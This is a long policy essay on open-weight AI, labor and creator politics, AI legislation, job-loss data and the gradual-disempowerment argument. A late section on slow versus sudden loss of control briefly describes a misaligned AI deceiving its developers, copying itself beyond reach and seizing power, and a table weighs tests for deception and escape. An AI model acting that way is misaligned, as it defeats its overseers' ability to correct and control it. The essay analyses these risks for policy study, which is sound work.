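Artists who support Zuckerberg on open weights may still disagree with him about consent for training data. In the same essay, he complained that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and he wants the government to reduce those restrictions. Strict consent rules would also be hard on small open developers.

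The practical appeal of open models for artists is independence. Artists can adapt a model to their own style, keep unfinished work off a company's servers, and continue a project when the company withdraws the version they use. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* gives the example of Anthropic retiring two Claude models, which forced everyone who had built on them to switch. The hardware can be expensive, though. According to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026), Meta says its larger open model, Muse Spark Open, runs on two linked Mac Studio computers. The smaller Muse Glimmer needs only one graphics card.

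Open weights also allow outside scrutiny, which creators have already used. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper, Mark Lemley and colleagues examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that its second-largest version had memorized about 42 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. The open weights let them measure this by calculating how likely the model was to produce each passage. Safety researchers also need weights to study how a model works internally. But most developers of open-weight models keep the training data private, so an author can test whether a model has memorized her book without learning where the developer got it. OLMo, from the nonprofit Ai2, is an exception because its developers also publish the data.

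Open models can help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, during the July break-in because closed models restrict work on cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models can prevent millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French safety nonprofit, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Closed developers could also give vetted defenders access to less restricted models, which would provide much of the same benefit without helping attackers. Hugging Face would have needed approval before the break-in to benefit from such access.

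Developers also argue that one more open model adds little risk when similar ones are already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. This is a fair defense of a single release, but if every developer uses it, each release becomes an excuse for a slightly more dangerous one.

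### Where creators and safety advocates stand

The disagreement is much better documented among technologists than among creators, though a few artists have clearly sided with open models. In November 2024, a group with early access to OpenAI's Sora video model made that access public to protest being treated as unpaid testers and publicity. The signatories of their open letter, including the artists Jake Elwes and Memo Akten, did not oppose AI in art. They recommended open-source video tools and urged artists to train models on their own data.

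The closest thing to opposition is a lawsuit by the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. They argue, among other things, that Stability AI distributes copies of their work whenever it distributes Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 a federal judge let this theory proceed. If it succeeds, publishing the weights of a model trained on scraped data could become much riskier than offering the model only as a hosted service. But the illustrators are also suing Midjourney, which doesn't publish its weights, so their complaint is mainly about unlicensed training.

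SAG-AFTRA has not targeted open-weight models either. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act, which the union supports, would make people liable for distributing a tool designed mainly to copy particular people without permission. That would cover many of the models Civitai banned, but not a general-purpose open model that a user adapts for the same purpose. The union also endorsed SB 1047, which many open-source developers opposed, but in its letter it stressed cyberattacks and bioweapons. These positions are thin evidence of what performers think about open weights, and they don't show that performers agree with one another.

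Some safety advocates favor openness up to a point. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and the Future of Life Institute's largest donor, wrote in May 2024 that superintelligence is very risky and nobody should rush to build it. But he also wanted strong open models that run on consumer hardware, so that people would not depend on a few central servers. His compromise works only while models that can run on such hardware stay safe. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year of their release.

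Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, argued in 2021 that publishing a large language model would help safety because researchers outside the big companies could study it. He now campaigns against building superintelligence. The two positions are compatible, since the models EleutherAI published in 2021 were far weaker than today's.

### SB 1047 and modified models

Open-source developers feared that SB 1047 would make them responsible for things they could not control. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in August 2024 that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source development because programmers would not build on software that someone might delete. By then Scott Wiener had narrowed the bill. In the California Legislature's final text, a "full shutdown" covered only models and modified copies "controlled by a developer", so a downloaded copy would have kept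 running.

The developer's duty of care was a more serious problem, because it was not limited in the same way. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Their safety tests had to account for changes made after training, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards". Since anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, a developer would have had to test the model without them. The developer could have released the model if it was harmless even then, but would have had to keep it closed if it posed an unreasonable risk of helping someone build a bioweapon.

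The bill would also have voided contract terms that waived liability for violations or passed it on to users, so developers could not have relied on the liability disclaimer in the usual open-source license. They would have had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as possible, that harm done by a modified copy could be traced to that copy, which is difficult when copies run on other people's computers. Only a company that fine-tuned a model very heavily would have taken on a developer's duties.

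The bill's final text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes almost every copy whose safeguards someone has removed, because removing them can take fewer than 100 examples and very little money. The developer still had to test for fine-tuning, so a court might have interpreted the definition to include those copies. But critics who feared liability for every hobbyist's version may have read the bill more broadly than a court would have.

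### Article 53 of the EU AI Act

European law takes almost the opposite approach, with copyright duties for every general-purpose model and strict safety duties for only some. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for a developer, as they stood in July 2026:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give documentation to companies that build products on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
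- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

The first two duties do not apply to a model under a free and open-source license if its developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The license must let people use, modify and distribute the model, so downloadable weights alone are not enough. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that the copyright duties remain because an open license does not necessarily reveal what a developer trained on or how it complied with copyright law.

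These duties give creators less than a requirement to get their consent before training would. The copyright policy must respect owners' reservations of rights, which is the kind of opt-out that Ed Newton-Rex objects to, and the summary need not list every work. But open and closed developers have the same duties to creators, and SB 1047 included no such duties.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the EU's term for dangers that could spread widely through society. The act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must also test for and reduce serious risks and report incidents, even if the weights are open. Safety advocates therefore get rules for the largest open models, but the act does not forbid releasing them.

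### What a restriction would cover in late 2026

Open models trail closed ones by only a few months. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, up from about three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate. Epoch's October 2026 estimate for cyberattacks is six to seven months. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten for earlier open models.

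The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at eight to ten months on private tests, almost twice as long as on public ones, which developers can more easily tune their models to. However, some outside hosts run open models badly, which can exaggerate the gap. The U.S. government's testing center, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models. Even ten months is a short time for a law to take effect, or for hospitals and water companies to prepare before criminals can download models with the same capabilities.

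A restriction on releases would now affect companies on three continents. Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, and Nvidia and the start-up Reflection followed later that month with models for businesses, according to *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* (PYMNTS). The French company Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4. In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026). Amazon released its first open-weight model around the start of December.

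An American law could stop Meta or Amazon from publishing weights, but not the Chinese developer Moonshot. In the week reported on December 3, Chinese models already processed 73 percent of the text sent through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, while American models processed 19 percent. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* notes that other measures of use favor American companies and that some of this traffic goes to closed models.

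Compute thresholds would also miss some capable open models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one-seventeenth of California's threshold in SB 53. Yet the model scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150. The newest open models are larger and may well exceed the EU threshold, but a company that trains efficiently can publish a dangerous model without reaching either threshold.

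Neither the American nor the Chinese government has moved to stop downloads of open-weight models. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that the White House's voluntary safety reviews reportedly leave out open models, and that a Chinese proposal for advance approval of AI exports would approve open-source technology automatically. They also describe an American order that keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian procurement but does not stop anyone else from using its models.

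DeepSeek has set some limits itself. Under a policy it published on December 3, approval to offer a model on its website no longer means approval to publish the weights, and it will test candidates for release with its online filters switched off, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists four risks that the policy covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Unlicensed training is not one of them. Safety advocates have asked other developers for much the same limits.

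## How job loss is linked to loss of human control

Unions and safety advocates mostly treat mass job loss and loss of human control as separate dangers. Some researchers argue that the first could cause the second, even if no AI system ever acts against human instructions. If they are right, the two groups share a reason for their alliance as well as support for the same bills, and unions that protect jobs also contribute a little to safety.

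### Why institutions might stop serving people

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They use the title phrase for a loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and consent.
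2. AI can replace those contributions.
3. Institutions that need people less will feel less pressure to serve them.
4. People may be unable to reverse the loss.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the influence people have without trying matters more. For over a century, about 60 percent of American GDP has gone to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

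The second step is a forecast that AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, including whatever new work appears. Earlier machines took over only particular tasks, such as weaving, and workers moved to others.

Competition drives the third step. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to a faster one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from military rivals. Meanwhile, the economy could boom, and people might live well on dividends or state payments while having less and less say. In a worse case, AI operations would drive up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

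The fourth step would turn a bad few decades into a permanent catastrophe, because people would need strikes, votes and protests to win back their influence, and those would already have lost their force. Companies that profited from AI would also spend some of the money on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. This step is also the hardest to check, because people who won back lost rights in the past always did so under rulers who still needed them.

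### Artists and machine-made culture

The argument involves artists because it covers culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define broadly, to include beliefs and customs as well as art. Ideas compete, and until now they have needed human minds to spread. That has limited the damage harmful ideas can do, because a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with it. AI can write songs and stories, pass them on and choose what people see. If AI systems also become a large part of the audience, the works that spread best may be the ones that suit AI systems.

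An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in a model from another company. The harm was small, but Sydney spread partly because language models reproduce it easily.

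Kulveit and colleagues expect human artists to survive in niche markets or as directors of AI-made work. They compare this future with the position of many Indigenous artists in North America, who have better tools and wider audiences than before but live in states where their cultures have little influence. They concede that such an outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people could no longer steer the culture they live in.

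Creators usually complain about AI training on their work without consent, but requiring consent would do little about this danger. A developer could pay every musician for training data and still flood the market with songs. Contract rules that protect a human writer's credit address the danger more directly. But the cultural argument is weaker than the economic one, because studios and recommendation algorithms already determine much of what people see. Audiences may also keep preferring work by people even as song generators improve, since many fans care who wrote a song.

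### The comparison with oil states

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think governments and companies invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten their hold on power. AI that could do nearly all human work would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

Drago and Laine compare the result with states that depend on oil or minerals for revenue. A government funded by oil has little financial reason to build schools, since an educated population would not produce more oil. Companies that own AI, and governments that tax them, would likewise have little financial reason to educate people. Drago and Laine also answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers. They say the demand might remain, but nobody with money would have a reason to fund the schools. This reply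 assumes that voters can no longer make the government fund schools, which is part of what the argument is supposed to show.

Oil states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both are autocracies, and each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers who fear revolt provide public services to prevent it. Drago and Laine reply that a government with advanced AI could detect a revolt early and put it down with drones.

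Norway fits Drago and Laine's argument less well. It had been a stable democracy for decades when it discovered oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse but doubt that many countries can build them in time. They also cite a 2019 study in which most states became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

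Political scientist Michael Ross reviewed this research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and contributes to violent conflict in poorer countries. The comparison with oil therefore gives good reason to fear that AI revenue would entrench existing dictatorships, but it is much weaker evidence that a democracy like the United States would stop serving its citizens. To reach that conclusion, Drago and Laine need their additional claim that AI, unlike oil, would also replace soldiers and officials.

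They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. In their view, the curse has taken hold once other countries' budgets start to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. But Norway would fail that test even though Norwegians are doing well, because the share of revenue from oil or corporate taxes measures how little a government depends on its people's work, not how badly it treats them.

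### What a strike is worth

Unions can see the argument most easily in a strike. Suppose a firm earns $100 a day and needs its workers for all of it, so a strike costs it $100 a day. If AI can do 80 percent of the work, the strike costs $20 a day. The firm only needs a system it can switch on when the workers walk out, even if it hasn't replaced anyone beforehand.

Workers whose contract keeps AI out are in a more awkward position. Suppose their firm takes in $100 a day and normally pays $60 of it in wages. Without AI, a strike stops the revenue but saves the wages, leaving the firm $40 a day worse off than usual. Now suppose AI could cheaply do 30 percent of the work but the contract forbids it. When the contract expires and the workers strike to renew it, the firm can use AI. It then loses $70 a day in revenue and saves $60 in wages, so it is only $10 worse off. The firm still needs people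 for 70 percent of the work, but the strike costs it just a quarter as much. A union that wins limits on AI may therefore struggle to keep them, which is a reason to put them into law while strikes are still effective.

In both examples, the AI's share of the work is worth something without the rest, but often it isn't. If AI did 80 percent of an airline's work but the planes still needed pilots, a pilots' strike would still cost the full $100, and fewer people would share the bargaining power. The electricians who build data centers may be in that position now. Some workers could gain bargaining power for years as AI takes over other work, until it can do their jobs too.

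### Votes, property and new work

People who lose their jobs can still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue and have less influence, with politicians relying on AI to draft laws and advise them on what to pass. A government that didn't need its citizens' taxes or cooperation would also risk less by ignoring them. Pensioners don't fit this argument well. Most of them do no paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. However, working voters may protect pensions because they expect to retire themselves. If nobody worked, that support might disappear, but so might the division between people who pay for benefits and people who receive them.

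People also keep their property. Anyone who owned shares in AI companies could do well without a job, and an essay in TIME, *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, expresses the hope that everyone can own "a piece of the AI future". Kulveit and colleagues cite the blogger Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to factory owners. The example shows that owners can lose influence when the economy grows quickly in a direction they don't control. But many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, which is far better than the paper's worst case. The larger problem is that many people own very little property.

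States could tax AI companies and distribute the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue, but they warn that redistribution would shift the problem elsewhere rather than solve it. Citizens who live on government payments depend on the state and have no economic leverage over it. A country that taxed AI heavily might also fall behind one that didn't. These are good reasons to worry about how a country pays its citizens. A legal right to a share of a public fund, for instance, would be harder to withdraw than a yearly grant.

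New jobs may appear, as they did after earlier waves of automation. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which uses American business records from 1978 onward, tracks employment at existing firms separately from employment at new ones and argues that job losses show up before job creation. If so, early losses would make the eventual damage look worse than it is. But early figures could also be too reassuring. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists' work, wages rise while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that is right, a healthy labor market in 2026 neither refutes nor supports their argument.

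The second premise also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including Kulveit's, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled at a level where it could draft contracts but could not be trusted to run a company, employers would still need many workers, who would keep their leverage.

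### Employment in 2026

The employment figures don't show the mass replacement that the argument predicts, though they may show the start of it among young workers. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect.

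Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

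Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. This is awkward for unions because people who were never hired don't belong to the union at that workplace, and the advance notice of AI-related job cuts that California's unions want wouldn't help them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and exposed and less exposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger than in national surveys, which they trace mostly to the education, health care and public administration sectors in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. But the gap remains when they leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates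 peaked.

There is no such warning in the unemployment figures. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's. Their unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so the paper compares June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. It finds no significant increase in their unemployment, either on its own or relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking adds nearly two points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

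Both studies can be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a restaurant is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data, but she isn't unemployed. The household survey also covers far fewer young workers than ADP's records, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a modest increase in unemployment.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also provides evidence against a large effect. It concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market for young people, because unemployment has risen both for young graduates and for young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to hold jobs exposed to AI. The institute led the labor letter to Congress on AI, so it had no obvious reason to play down the threat.

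In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum cites a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. But growing firms can afford both new software and new staff, so the study doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

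Remote work may explain part of the decline in junior hiring. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research suggesting that remote work makes junior workers more expensive to train. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found their gap after accounting for remote work.

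Freelance writers have clearer grounds for complaint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. It also describes a Danish study that found no discernible effect on overall employment, and a British study that found firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff.

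AI is therefore a plausible cause of weaker hiring in some entry-level jobs, but it has not noticeably reduced overall demand for workers. None of these studies measures bargaining power, which could fall before employment does. If a strike failed because the employer could use AI to do the strikers' work, that would be more direct evidence for the disempowerment argument than a one-point rise in unemployment.

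### A slow loss and a sudden takeover

Many safety advocates worry about a much faster loss of control, in which a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) might deceive its developers, copy itself beyond their reach and seize power. In the slow scenario, people could end up with little influence even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, such as making an employer's accounting cheaper or a ministry's decisions faster.

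Making AI reliably obedient would help against a takeover, but it could speed up the gradual loss of human control that comes from replacing workers, because employers replace people sooner with systems they trust. Protecting jobs could slow that loss, but a union could save every job in the country without doing anything about a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

| Policy | Slow loss of influence | Sudden takeover |
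|---|---|---|
| Testing models for deception and escape | Little effect, since obedient models also replace workers | Addresses it directly |
| Taxing AI revenue and paying citizens | Protects incomes but makes people depend on the state | No direct effect |
| Requiring human approval for important decisions | Keeps people involved, if they can understand what they approve | Helps only if the system can't get around them |
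| Union limits on AI at work | Preserve leverage where unions are strong | Little effect |
| Banning superintelligence | Partial, since weaker AI could still replace many workers | Addresses the most dangerous systems, if governments can enforce it |

A superintelligence ban is the main proposal here that offers both groups something substantial. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on measuring human influence, strengthening democratic institutions and learning how to keep a whole economy in line with what people want. They regard limits on AI's role as stopgaps, because companies will work harder to avoid a limit the more money it costs them.

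### The rhetoric of replacement

Max Tegmark calls the industry's current course a "race to replace". The phrase suits a coalition because "replace" can mean taking people's jobs, taking decisions out of human hands or doing away with humanity. The preamble to the Pro-Human AI Declaration begins with people losing their roles as creators and caregivers, which listeners can already picture. Using one word for all three makes the link between losing those roles and losing control seem more direct than it is. Kulveit and colleagues need a long argument to connect the two, and much of that argument is still disputed.

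Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, also described AI as "a flood of millions of new digital immigrants" who work at superhuman speed for less than the minimum wage, and called it a greater threat to jobs than immigration (Fortune, 2026). Drago and Laine use almost the same image in a footnote. The comparison explains why wages might fall, but immigrants spend their pay, join unions and often become voters. AI systems do none of this by default, and the disempowerment argument is about that difference. Fortune also reported that AI "is causing" a 13 percent decline in jobs for early-career workers, citing an earlier version of the Stanford study, although the researchers say they haven't established the cause.

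Senator Bernie Sanders usually mentions job loss and loss of human control together without linking them, as in his December 2 speech and his data center bill. He comes closest to linking them when he says that billionaires are using AI to reshape the economy and democracy. This is closer to *The Intelligence Curse* than to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because it blames people who want power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control without anyone planning it, as companies and governments each follow their own incentives. If they are right, taking AI away from billionaires would not be enough to prevent this.

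Unions also talk about control, but mostly of the workplace, as when they ask for a person to review each dismissal. The labor letter to Congress is about rights and livelihoods. The teachers' and actors' unions signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but not its preamble about replacement. Lorena Gonzalez's phrase "existential threat" and Randi Weingarten's demand that "the human being is in charge of society" go further than most union statements. But no major union appears to have argued that workers who lose their bargaining power will lose their political power as a result.

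Gonzalez already relies on that connection. Her hint that union members might not canvass for Gavin Newsom matters only while candidates need human volunteers. A candidate who could use AI to persuade voters would have less reason to listen to her. Union leaders may be reluctant to say this openly, because they would be telling their members that strikes and canvassing could soon become much less effective.

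## Whether distant risks draw attention away from present harms

Some critics think that talk of losing control to AI hurts workers and creators by drawing attention away from damage AI is already doing. They may mean that the public worries less about present harms, that legislators spend less time on them, or that donors and organizers turn to other issues. An experiment can test the effect on public worry, but talk of extinction could take up legislators' time without changing voters' opinions. Testing the effects on legislatures and funding requires records of bills and grants.

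### Who makes the complaint

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper criticizing large language models, argued in March 2023 that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter drew attention away from present harms. In a statement published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and said the letter addressed none of the harms under way, including worker exploitation and "massive data theft". They wanted artists and gig workers, among others, to have a say. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and objected mainly to its emphasis. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege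 that some of us don't have".

Others soon made similar arguments. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to one of them, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of human-level AI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while current systems affect their citizens.

None of these critics was speaking for a union or a creators' body. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) shows that Liz Shuler was talking about employers and lawmakers when she said AI "is a right now issue," although the remark sounds like a rebuke to safety advocates. She described a worker who felt ill, got an instruction from an AI system to keep working or risk dismissal, and died. In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers,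 94 percent wanted to know if AI was monitoring them, and only 7 percent said their employer had disclosed it. The article does not mention safety advocates, and five months later Shuler was on the program of the Future of Life Institute's assembly.

No prominent artist appears to have made the complaint in 2025 or 2026 either. Adam Conover mocked talk of a robot uprising in 2024 but campaigned for SB 1047. The AFL-CIO has even borrowed the safety advocates' vocabulary, warning of "the existential risks that AI poses to workers", by which it meant risks to their jobs, privacy and rights.

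Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, argues in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* that policymakers are "too distracted" by science fiction to notice a financial bubble. He criticizes Bernie Sanders for meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. But he considers fears of mass job loss "just as speculative" as fears of extinction. By his reasoning, a union leader who predicts millions of layoffs is also distracting people. He may be right about the bubble, since investors can lose money on a technology that works. His claim that AI agents mostly repeat and amplify errors is harder to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face.

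### What happens to public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments in 2024 with paid survey takers on the website Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. No one took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

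Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. They later decided that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The June study used all three questions.

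The extinction headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both February and June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses in the study.

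| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 in February (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 in May (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 in May (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, the 0.42-point fall for impact in May, and it did not recur in June. The June result for impact has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it is consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 points but not with one as large as May's. Averaging the two gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points out of ten, which is too small to matter much. People in all groups also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

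*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the study that the distraction claim ["simply is not true"]. That overstates the result, because participants answered right after reading five headlines, while the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas an editor who runs a story about extinction may have to drop one about hiring software. Hoes herself was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulators'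 attention.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest later work is by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested campaign messages to find ones that work. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. People became more concerned about AI when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers did not test for distraction, but their finding makes it less plausible that extinction warnings distract the public, because warnings that move few people are unlikely to draw their attention away from concerns about jobs.

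### Legislators' time

Unions and safety groups could compete for legislators' time if they asked for different things. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sets out the principles behind its Workers First agenda, has the labor side's fullest list of demands. Its eight priorities begin with collective bargaining and include copyright, job training, government purchasing and civil rights. The California Labor Federation's 2026 program focuses more narrowly on the workplace. Piedmont Exedra's *'Be on the right side of history'* (2026) describes the federation's main bill, SB 947, as a reboot of one from the year before.

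The safety group Encode lists eight recent wins, including frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, the defeat of the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes deepfake pornography a federal crime. None of the eight concerns layoffs, workplace surveillance or copyright. The Alliance for Secure AI has similar interests in Washington. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a Fortune article by its senior policy manager, covers the fight over preemption and two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

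The next table lists 21 demands from the two labor programs, the measures Encode has won or endorsed, and the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement. Five come from both labor and safety groups, nine only from labor, and seven only from safety groups. These totals would change if the demands were divided more finely.

| Who asks for it | Demands |
|---|---|
| Both | Testing of AI systems; whistleblower protection; liability for AI companies; state authority over AI; penalties for harmful deepfakes |
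| Labor only | Stronger bargaining rights; notice and income support when AI cuts jobs; human review of hiring and firing; limits on workplace monitoring; training consent with pay; union-run job training; workers' involvement in publicly funded research; standards for government purchases; protection from biased decisions |
| Safety groups only | Published plans for managing catastrophic risk; reports of safety incidents; outside audits of frontier developers; prohibition of superintelligence; human control of nuclear launches; public research on how models work internally; limits on OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company |

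Even the shared demands differ in scope. The AFL-CIO wants whistleblower protection for any worker who reports harm from AI. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, protects only employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

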